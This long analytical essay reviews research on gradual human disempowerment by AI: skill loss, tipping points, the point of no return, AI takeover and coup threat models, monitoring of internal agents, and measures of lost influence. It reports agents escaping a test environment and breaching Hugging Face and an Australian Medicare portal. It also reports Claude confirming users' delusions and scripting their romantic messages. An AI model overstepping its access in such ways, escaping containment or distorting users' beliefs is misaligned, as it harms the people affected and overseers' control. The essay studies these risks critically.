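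The evidence for the cliff is weak. Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate in each of four fields to a single observation, which they acknowledge leaves no other data to test the fit. One of these observations comes from the Polish study, which they describe as measuring doctors after the AI was removed, although the centres were still using it. They also fit the model to mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but they use internet adoption as a measure of delegation, and many other things about schools changed in those years.

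A more basic problem is the model's assumption that relearning depends on the skill people still have. Children who know nothing about fractions learn them from teachers. A society would be stuck in the way the model describes only if it had also lost its teachers, its textbooks and anyone able to write new ones. That is conceivable for a craft that depends on tacit knowledge, but hard to imagine for most of what people learn at school.

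### Thresholds, speed and cascades

At a tipping point, a small change in conditions leads to a large change in the system, often one that people can't undo by restoring the old conditions. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways this happens in nature. Applying these mechanisms to institutions is an analogy, since there are no agreed equations for hospitals and governments like those ecologists use for lakes or forests.

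The classic case of a change that is hard to reverse is crossing a threshold. A ball resting in a valley hardly moves as the valley slowly gets shallower, but once the valley disappears, the ball rolls into another one. Restoring the first valley doesn't bring the ball back. Similarly, a hospital might run well with fewer and fewer radiologists until too few remain to train new ones.

A fast change can also cause tipping, even if a slower change of the same size would do no harm. The valley shifts sideways so quickly that the ball is left outside it. If AI took over routine scans over twenty years, radiologists might adapt, because older doctors could retire and younger ones could train for different work. If it took two years, experienced staff might leave before anyone had worked out what work they were still needed for. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages do not collapse if automation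 is slow enough for investment to keep up.

A tipping point in one system can trigger one in another. If hospitals stop hiring radiologists, medical schools may close their radiology courses. Regulators then can't recruit experts to check the AI, and insurers may refuse to cover any hospital that uses radiologists instead of AI. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. A single large shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, can also start the process.

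Cascades can also spread among similar organisations. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) studies how harmful conduct spreads through an institution, but its basic example also works for delegation. Suppose each of ten hospitals will delegate its scans once a certain number of the others, its threshold, have done so. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first hospital delegates unprompted, the next follows it, and eventually all ten have delegated. If five hospitals have a threshold of 0 and the other five a threshold of 9, the process stops at five. The average threshold is 4.5 in both cases, so a survey that reported only the average willingness to delegate could not distinguish them.

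Harris and Topaz assume that nobody who has joined in ever stops. But even if the hospitals could stop delegating, one that did so alone would soon start again, because the nine others still delegating would be enough to meet every threshold in the first group.

### Would early-warning signals work for institutions?

The best-known sign that an ecosystem is close to a threshold is that it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A lake that is about to turn permanently murky, for example, takes longer to clear after each storm. A hospital could run a similar test by timing how long it takes to return to normal after a short AI outage. If a two-day outage caused one day of delays last year and a week of delays this year, the staff are probably losing the ability to cope without AI.

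The method would be less reliable for institutions than it sounds. Hastings and colleagues say that many proposed early-warning methods need longer and better data than ecologists have, and institutions usually have even less. A lake goes through many storms, but a good AI system may fail only once in several years. Between outages, the hospital may have changed its staff, software and way of counting delays. Managers can also make recovery look faster by redefining what counts as normal.

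Slowing recovery is mainly a sign of a threshold that a system approaches gradually. It may give little warning when conditions change too quickly for the system to cope, or when a rival's decision forces a hospital to follow within weeks. Institutions have an advantage over lakes because people can deliberately switch off an AI system to test whether staff can still do the work, even if the test reveals little about how close they are to a threshold.

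### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer materially change the outcome, even if the harm comes later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, applied the idea to AI in a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people trying to reduce the risk should care less about the day AI systems seize power than about the day they themselves lose the ability to do much about it, which could be years earlier.

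The loss of skills could create such a gap. Suppose a country closes its last training course for radiologists in 2030. The number of radiologists then falls every year, but the country can still reopen the course while there is someone to teach it. The last teachers die or retire for good in 2045. The AI reads scans well until 2050, when it begins to miss tumours. People could have prevented this harm with reasonable effort only until 2045, five years before it appeared.

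The country crossed a threshold in 2030, when its workforce began to shrink, but it had another fifteen years to act. Hastings and colleagues describe the same delay in coral reefs. A reef that has begun shifting to a different state may still be saved by fairly quick action, because reefs change slowly. Passing a tipping point therefore doesn't always mean passing the point of no return, and people who assume it does could give up too early.

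The point of no return also depends on who is trying to act. After 2045, the country in the example could no longer recover alone, but it could still invite teachers from abroad. Humanity as a whole has no such outside help. RAND's end state, in which a single coalition decides everything, would be past the point of no return only if nobody inside or outside that coalition could replace it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats disempowerment as permanent only when people no longer have any realistic means of regaining their influence. People who hand over authority may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper adds that each step, from delegation to lost influence and from lost influence to lost means of recovery, needs its own evidence.

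Evidence that a society has passed the point of no return will be hard to obtain. People can prove that they haven't passed it by taking back something they had delegated to AI. A failed attempt proves much less, because they might have succeeded with more money, more time or a better plan. A society could therefore argue for years about whether it was too late, and lose its remaining chances to reverse the delegation in the meantime.

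### The proposed reversibility threshold

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a more specific limit for institutions, a "reversibility threshold" beyond which people can't rebuild their lost capacity through normal institutional processes. A ministry could hire and train experts again before it reaches the threshold, but afterwards rebuilding would cost so much for so long that the ministry would always find it more sensible to spend the money on AI.

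This threshold would usually come before the point of no return, because a country can act outside its normal processes. Governments at war, for example, have trained whole new workforces in a few years without asking whether it was the cheapest option.

According to the paper, the threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much an institution has delegated, and whether the losses are concentrated among junior staff, senior staff or both. The threshold is still a hypothesis, because the paper leaves open where it lies and nobody has yet measured it for a real institution.

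The paper's simulated dates for reaching the threshold may make the idea look better established than it is. In the model behind them, each year's capacity is the previous year's multiplied by

1 − 0.08 × (share of decisions delegated) − 0.09 (if people leave their capacity unused)

When everything is delegated and nobody practices, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. The paper takes these rates from research on quite different subjects, such as outsourcing in manufacturing. It supports the 9% rate partly with a psychology article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title does not suggest that skills fade over time.

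The equation also has no term for learning, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Because the model assumes that lost capacity never returns, it can't help identify the point at which a loss becomes permanent. A useful test would have to let people rebuild capacity, as the Norwegian trial did for endoscopists, and then check whether rebuilding was disproportionately harder for institutions that had delegated more or for longer.

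## How gradual dependence can end in a sudden loss of control

Each year, a hospital can lose a little of its ability to work without AI. It may not notice until the AI goes down and the accumulated loss causes a sudden disaster.

Suppose a hospital's AI goes down for more than ten days once a century on average, for more than five days once every 25 years, and for more than two days once every four years. At first the staff can manage without it for ten days. As older colleagues retire, that falls to five days and then to two. The outages have become no more frequent, but the hospital now faces one it can't handle every four years instead of every hundred. It still works as well as ever on nearly every day in between.

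### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh proposes, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

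The harm also spreads differently. A superintelligence could reach nearly every important system, and each gain in computing power would help it acquire more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage one group of institutions, such as financial markets or the news media. The damage spreads where these groups connect, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag rather than a steady decline, because societies may partly recover.

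Her main illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can use insecure household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories can use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new ones have appeared, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

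Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and crash already unstable financial markets. Protests and riots follow, and order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful. AI systems in healthcare and communications, which used to make small errors, start making serious ones. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

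Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario, an attack on the power grids of three continents, is a large shock. It would do enormous damage to a healthy society too, so the scenario can't show how much the earlier erosion mattered. A better test would compare the effects of the same shock on a weakened society and a healthy one. The computer simulations she recommends could make that comparison.

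The hypothesis depends on society crossing critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say where they lie. In a footnote, she suggests that researchers could set them using risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and regular monitoring. But there may be no single value to find. In the hospital example, whether the hospital has lost too much depends on how long the next outage lasts. It may be more useful to ask how large a shock a society could absorb.

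Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but poor evidence that societies can't recover from them. The same connections also let unaffected regions send help.

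*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps identify a gap in Kasirzadeh's account. A catastrophe becomes permanent only if the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future. Kasirzadeh explains in detail how the harm spreads, and distrust between people is a plausible reason why they might fail to stop it. She says much less about why the survivors could never rebuild.

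Her scenario also ends differently from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy and the state keep running but no longer serve people. In her scenario, people lose influence because the institutions they acted through have stopped working, and AI systems might have no more control over events than anyone else.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe a state of vulnerability that can develop gradually and then allow one failure to cause a sudden loss of control. In this state, an advanced AI system has enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause that loss, or could acquire them without further human help.

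Access here means what an AI system can technically reach, and permissions are what its operators authorise it to do. A hospital's AI can normally order drugs only if it is connected to the ordering system and authorised to place orders. Even then, it could do little harm if it lacked the ability to carry out a long series of actions.

Where people use the system also matters. An AI that transcribes old military documents is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues single out critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research as high-stakes settings. Failures there do more damage and can spread before anyone has time to respond, though they aren't necessarily more frequent.

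A society could enter a state of vulnerability because people grant AI systems too much. They might misjudge a system, accept extra risk because it is useful, or feel they have to keep up with a rival. AI systems could also cause this state themselves by bypassing their limits or exploiting a weakness to reach resources nobody meant to give them. Stix and colleagues expect people to be careful at first, but they expect economic and military competition to eventually make them less careful.

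Stix and colleagues call the trigger for a sudden loss of control a catalyst. It can be misalignment, meaning that the system has unintended goals, or an ordinary malfunction, in which the system stops working properly. For example, users found that a rare string of letters in a question made some early GPT models explain the word "distribute" instead of answering. Stix and colleagues compare a state of vulnerability to a bomb that needs only a spark, since a catalyst would do little without that vulnerability.

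### Would the danger have to last for ever?

According to Stix and colleagues, a society in a state of vulnerability would probably lose control eventually. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction. Each change in a system's abilities, setting, access or permissions would also create a new risk, so they call every deployment "a roll of the dice". They conclude that people would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" by indefinitely maintaining testing, monitoring, limits on what AI can do, and emergency plans.

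Whether humans would eventually lose control depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, the chance of losing it within a century is 63%, and over a long enough period the chance approaches 100%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and falls steadily, halving every ten years as safeguards improve, the chance of ever losing control is only about 14%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their argument can't show which case is more realistic.

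They also assume too quickly that a malfunction would lead to disaster. Nobody can rule out malfunctions, but most, like the odd answer about "distribute", harm nobody. Airliners fly safely with parts that sometimes fail, because other parts and the crew can compensate. If only certain malfunctions in certain places could cause a loss of control, the fact that some malfunction is inevitable doesn't make a loss of control inevitable. The definition obscures this by describing vulnerability as a state in which a catalyst is enough to cause a loss of control.

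Stix and colleagues rely partly on the precautionary principle. They think people should treat a society in this state as unsafe because nobody could prove that it was safe. The principle is a sensible guide to action, but it isn't evidence about what will happen.

Their argument does support the more modest conclusion that lost skills can turn a temporary vulnerability into a lasting one, even if they never cause a disaster by themselves. As long as people leave an AI system with enough access to cause a disaster, they depend on safeguards continuing to work. They can end this dependence only by taking the access back, which a hospital that has lost its radiologists may be unable to do.

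### When people use AI to seize power

Stix and colleagues think that loss of control is implausible without misalignment or malfunction. Their account therefore leaves out a coup in which AI systems do exactly what their operators want. Most citizens would lose control to the people behind such a coup.

Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power over a state. Coups have always needed many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep ministries running, and any of them might refuse, warn someone or change sides. Automating security forces and administration would remove much of that check. Davidson and co-authors were particularly worried about AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

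Automating an army could make a coup more likely to succeed before anyone attempts one. Suppose the plotters need 20 military units, and each human commander has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If AI that follows the plotters' orders commands ten of the units, the chance rises to 11%. If it commands 15, the chance is 33%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and plotters may not need every unit. Still, a country could automate its army one unit at a time and see no change in daily life, while a coup became many times more likely to succeed. Automation could instead make a coup less likely to succeed if the AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders, whoever gave them.

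A coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. Plotters who replaced soldiers with AI would have few people left who could disarm it, so they would have to trust it. If the AI had goals of its own, replacing the soldiers would have removed the main obstacle to its taking power. But if it seized a country and then obeyed the person who gave the order, that would be some evidence that it did what its operators wanted, though everyone else would still have lost power to that person.

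### Two break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a closed test environment and breached a working system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* describes this breach and a second case, which OpenAI found while looking for other misbehaviour by its models. On 18 June, during an internal test, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

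The known harm was small. The agent reached files that weren't public, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information consisted only of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider breach of the network, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Contacts with the websites of three other public bodies appeared normal. The government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce, which will consider whether anyone broke the law.

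On Stix and colleagues' scale, the Medicare breach was a deviation, because it was easy to contain and appears to have cost far less than their threshold of about $1.4 billion. The Hugging Face breach was more worrying, because the agents escaped an environment meant to hold them. But it would also count as a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion, which few cyberattacks on a single company do.

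The scale does not account for how long people took to discover the breach. OpenAI noticed the Medicare activity in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox. The government's systems had failed to detect it. Because Stix and colleagues estimate persistence from cost, a low-cost breach that goes unnoticed for months scores as low as one stopped within an hour. If the agent had reached a hospital's drug-ordering system instead of old statistics, the twelve-week delay could have mattered more than anything else about the case.

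The two breaches fit the idea that a catalyst is dangerous only when a system also has enough access and capability. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" in the Australian case, but no disaster followed. In both breaches, the agents gained access that nobody had given them, which illustrates on a small scale how AI systems could create a state of vulnerability themselves.

These incidents don't show how fast the danger is growing. OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehaviour a week before the Medicare news, but it was looking harder than before, which turns up more cases. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, and they list the problem of recognising which ones as an open research question.

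### How long might the middle period last?

The intermediate stages would matter much less if they lasted only a few months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a slow and a fast way to lose control. In the slow version, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition pushes companies and governments to rely on AI more and more, until nobody can remove it without risking economic collapse or military defeat.

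In the sudden version of losing control, AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, equivalent to about a million human researchers. If this made AI progress even ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year.

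The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, though it is modest compared with a million extra researchers and leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as scarce computer chips and slow experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues add that losing control would be "highly likely" if people let such a process run at full speed. They argue that current safeguards have limited reliability and that nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't establish how likely a loss of control is.

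Competition could make governments accept a lot of risk. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of more than one in ten of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

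The best-known detailed account of a fast rise is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the United States, racing China, gives the AI more and more authority over the economy and the armed forces, until the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Stix and colleagues include the scenario among their four cases of human extinction. The scenario combines gradual delegation with a sudden end, but both happen within about three years.

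AI 2027 presented its timeline as plausible, not certain, and later updates changed the dates. Many other experts have expected progress to take much longer. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That survey is old for such a fast-moving field. It also asked about a different milestone from the automation of AI research, which could come well before AI can do every task. The two forecasts therefore don't give a reliable range for how long the middle period will last.

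A fast rise to superintelligence would shorten the stages and also affect how much human expertise remained, because people and institutions don't all change as fast as AI. If radiologists who stop reading scans lose 5% of their skill a year, as in the earlier example, they keep 90% of it after two years but only 36% after twenty. A country would still have most of its experts and working procedures after a fast rise, but little time to use them. A slow rise would give it plenty of time to act, but by the end it might no longer have the people it needed.

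Some stages might not happen. Wages, elections and culture could look almost normal on the day a laboratory lost control of its most capable system. By the measures Kulveit and colleagues use, society would have lost little influence, even though one laboratory was already in a state of vulnerability. Christiano makes a similar point, that the whole process could take place inside a single laboratory if progress is fast enough.

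The middle period could also continue after superintelligence arrives, since even a very capable AI might need time to build factories and robots. In *AI 2027*, people survive for more than two years after its arrival. During such a period, people might still hold elections and run companies, but their influence could depend on what the AI allowed.

The middle period is also more useful if people learn quickly what AI systems have done. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks. If a decade of AI progress took place in one year, more than two years' worth would take place in twelve weeks.

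## Measuring how much influence people have lost

Two hospitals each use AI to read 95% of their scans. At the first, the radiologists spend the time they save on difficult cases, and they often correct the AI. At the second, they sign each report after ten seconds because the next one is waiting. A survey of AI use would give both hospitals the same score, although only the second has lost much influence over its diagnoses.

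*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed measures can count a change as disempowerment even when people haven't lost anything important. For example, programmers who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many people would see the change as good. One reader replied that a musical instrument is also a technology, and that it lets people compose music they could never have worked out with their voices alone.

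The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. Someone with a remote control for the whole universe has little power if he doesn't know what the buttons do. Similarly, an artist who can produce the picture she had in mind has more control than one who keeps generating pictures until she likes one.

A measure that could tell the two hospitals apart would have to show whether the radiologists would notice a wrong reading and could change it. It would also need a baseline, since a patient who could never get a second opinion didn't lose that option because of AI. It would have to identify who lost influence, because managers may gain what doctors lose. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in budgets, laws and staffing over the same years.

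### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors released *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. They analysed 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025, all from the consumer version of Claude. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

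The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, then submit the comment even though it misstates her view.

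A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, which they call disempowerment potential. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if she always acts in their interests.

A small AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on three scales, one each for beliefs, value judgments and actions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

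| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

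People fairly often let Claude make an isolated but significant decision for them, but they rarely let it run their lives.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure for relationships at about 9.5%.) Software development came up in about 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. A measure based on total AI use would therefore give the most weight to the topic where such potential is rarest.

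In the worst conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" when users suspected that someone was spying on them. It called people's partners toxic or narcissistic based on one side of the story. It also wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers.

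The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in about one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in one in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when these conditions were more severe.

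### How reliable are the ratings?

To check the AI's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The AI's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each scale has only four levels and a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones.

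Severe cases are also so rare that a few mistakes could distort the results. If the AI wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported severe cases for beliefs. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule that out. The method missed cases too. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

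### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

More people were discussing high-risk topics by the end of the period, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change of subject can't explain the whole increase. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though it continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or they may have sent fewer complaints as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.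 The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify those cases. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs approved more often than average. Asking people whether they feel disempowered, another idea in the forum post, would therefore miss some of the people who have lost the most influence.

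High approval might also influence how developers train AI. They often use a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or raise it much. This suggests that ordinary training of this kind may not fix the problem, although artificial conversations are weak evidence of how often the problem arises.

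### Potential is not harm

The study found much less evidence of harm than of potential for harm. In about one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600 (0.018%), they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some of these users sent messages Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no confirmed cases of harm to users' value judgments.

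The true rates are probably higher than the study found, as its researchers note, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it. The study also has no comparison group. People took bad advice from friends and horoscopes before AI existed, and someone who believes her neighbours are spying on her may have believed it before she used Claude. To find out what difference Claude made, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, or follow the same people over time.

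The study also counts conversations rather than people. If severe cases involving beliefs were spread evenly across users, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one such case that year. If a few people account for most of the cases, the risk for nearly everyone else is much lower. Which of these is true can't be told from the published rates, and each would call for a different remedy.

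Situational disempowerment is also narrower than a loss of influence. The researchers say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if he understands his situation and acts on his values. A worker who has lost his job to AI and can't affect any government decision could get a perfect score. The study only covers individuals' judgment while they use one company's product, not the economy or the state. It leaves out Claude's business customers, and other assistants may behave differently. But the researchers published their rating instructions, so rival companies could run the same analysis on their own data.

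### Wages and work

Labour's share of national income is the best-measured indicator of whether people are losing economic influence. Statistical offices have published it for decades. A lasting fall would leave workers with less income to use to influence firms and politicians. But trade, weaker unions and rising rents can also reduce the share, and it fell in the 2000s, long before companies used chatbots.

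The labour share may also give a late warning. In the example from Korinek and Suh's model, it stays high until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks, then collapses. A government that waited for a clear fall would have little time to act.

Tests of what AI can do might give earlier warning. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance-style projects an AI can complete without help. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the index came out. The index measures how much work people could hand over to AI, but not how much they have handed over or what influence they lost by doing so.

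The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, so the newer, higher figures aren't directly comparable. A firm counts as a user whether one employee polishes emails with AI or AI sets all its prices, so the survey tracks how fast AI spreads but not who makes the decisions.

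### Decisions inside companies

No statistical office counts the decisions that companies make, so nobody can calculate what share of them AI makes. It's also unclear what to count, since a supermarket's software may set 10,000 prices a day while the board makes one decision about closing a warehouse.

The closest available data come from AI companies, which can see how customers use their products. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57% of uses were what Anthropic calls augmentation, in which people worked with Claude, and the other 43% were what it calls automation, in which Claude did the task directly. In a later edition of the research, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Anthropic (2026) has since added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude.

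The Claude.ai study shows why treating automation as lost influence and augmentation as safe could be wrong. A man who asks Claude to translate a menu has automated a task without losing any influence. Someone who goes back to it a hundred times for the next line to send his girlfriend might be counted under augmentation, though he has handed over much more.

### What people read and who writes the law

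Nobody regularly publishes a count of how much widely read material comes from AI. Researchers can check samples of web pages with software that detects AI writing, but it makes mistakes. The number of AI-written pages is also a poor measure of influence, because a million pages that nobody reads matter less than one AI summary at the top of a popular search engine's results. A better measure would be the share of people's reading time spent on text an AI wrote or selected, which the large platforms could estimate from their own records.

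The share of stories written by AI would need interpretation as a measure of lost influence. Readers who choose AI-written stories and can easily switch to human-written ones have kept their influence. They have lost some if they can't find human-written stories, or if writers have to get past an AI filter before anyone sees their work.

There is only scattered evidence of AI's role in lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that members of Britain's House of Commons use AI to help write speeches, based on sudden changes in the language of debates. Such analyses can miss people who use AI carefully and wrongly flag people who have picked up its style.

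A legislature could collect better data by requiring a note on every bill about how its drafters used AI. It would still have to record how often members changed the text, because an AI-written bill that a committee rewrites may reflect elected members' decisions more than a bill that lobbyists wrote and no member read.

### How much AI research does AI lead?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own research and development (R&D) Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

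Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its internal messages and documents from July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of involvement. If Claude tends to overstate or understate its own part in the work, the index will be wrong in the same direction.

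The index may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. Nearly two-thirds of the work was at level 3 in August, and a modest improvement in Claude could move many similar tasks from level 3 to level 4. If the ratings are sound, the rise from 1% to 26% is evidence of more delegation, but it doesn't mean people lost a quarter of their influence in six months, because someone still supervises level 4 work by definition. If people also choose which model to build and whether to release it, they keep the most important decisions even when Claude leads most of the tasks.

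METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its broad questions and the framing of those questions. The new index uses work records instead of a survey, which should help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. Until those evaluators publish their findings, the 26% figure relies on Anthropic's own reporting.

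### The gap between needed and actual oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to show whether people still oversee AI research. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. More automation can change both. The research needs less checking if the AI makes fewer mistakes, but far more if the AI runs a hundred times as many experiments. A company may also have enough experts to oversee the work but not ask them to.

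Some of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would be fairly easy to collect, such as a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. Recording how researchers divide their time, or how often AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, would take more effort. One of the hardest measures involves regularly reviewing past AI-written code and analyses to see how many had defects and how closely people had checked them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, that is much more worrying than either change alone.

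Anthropic's monitoring figures show why the amount of oversight is hard to judge. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people saw about 50 of them.

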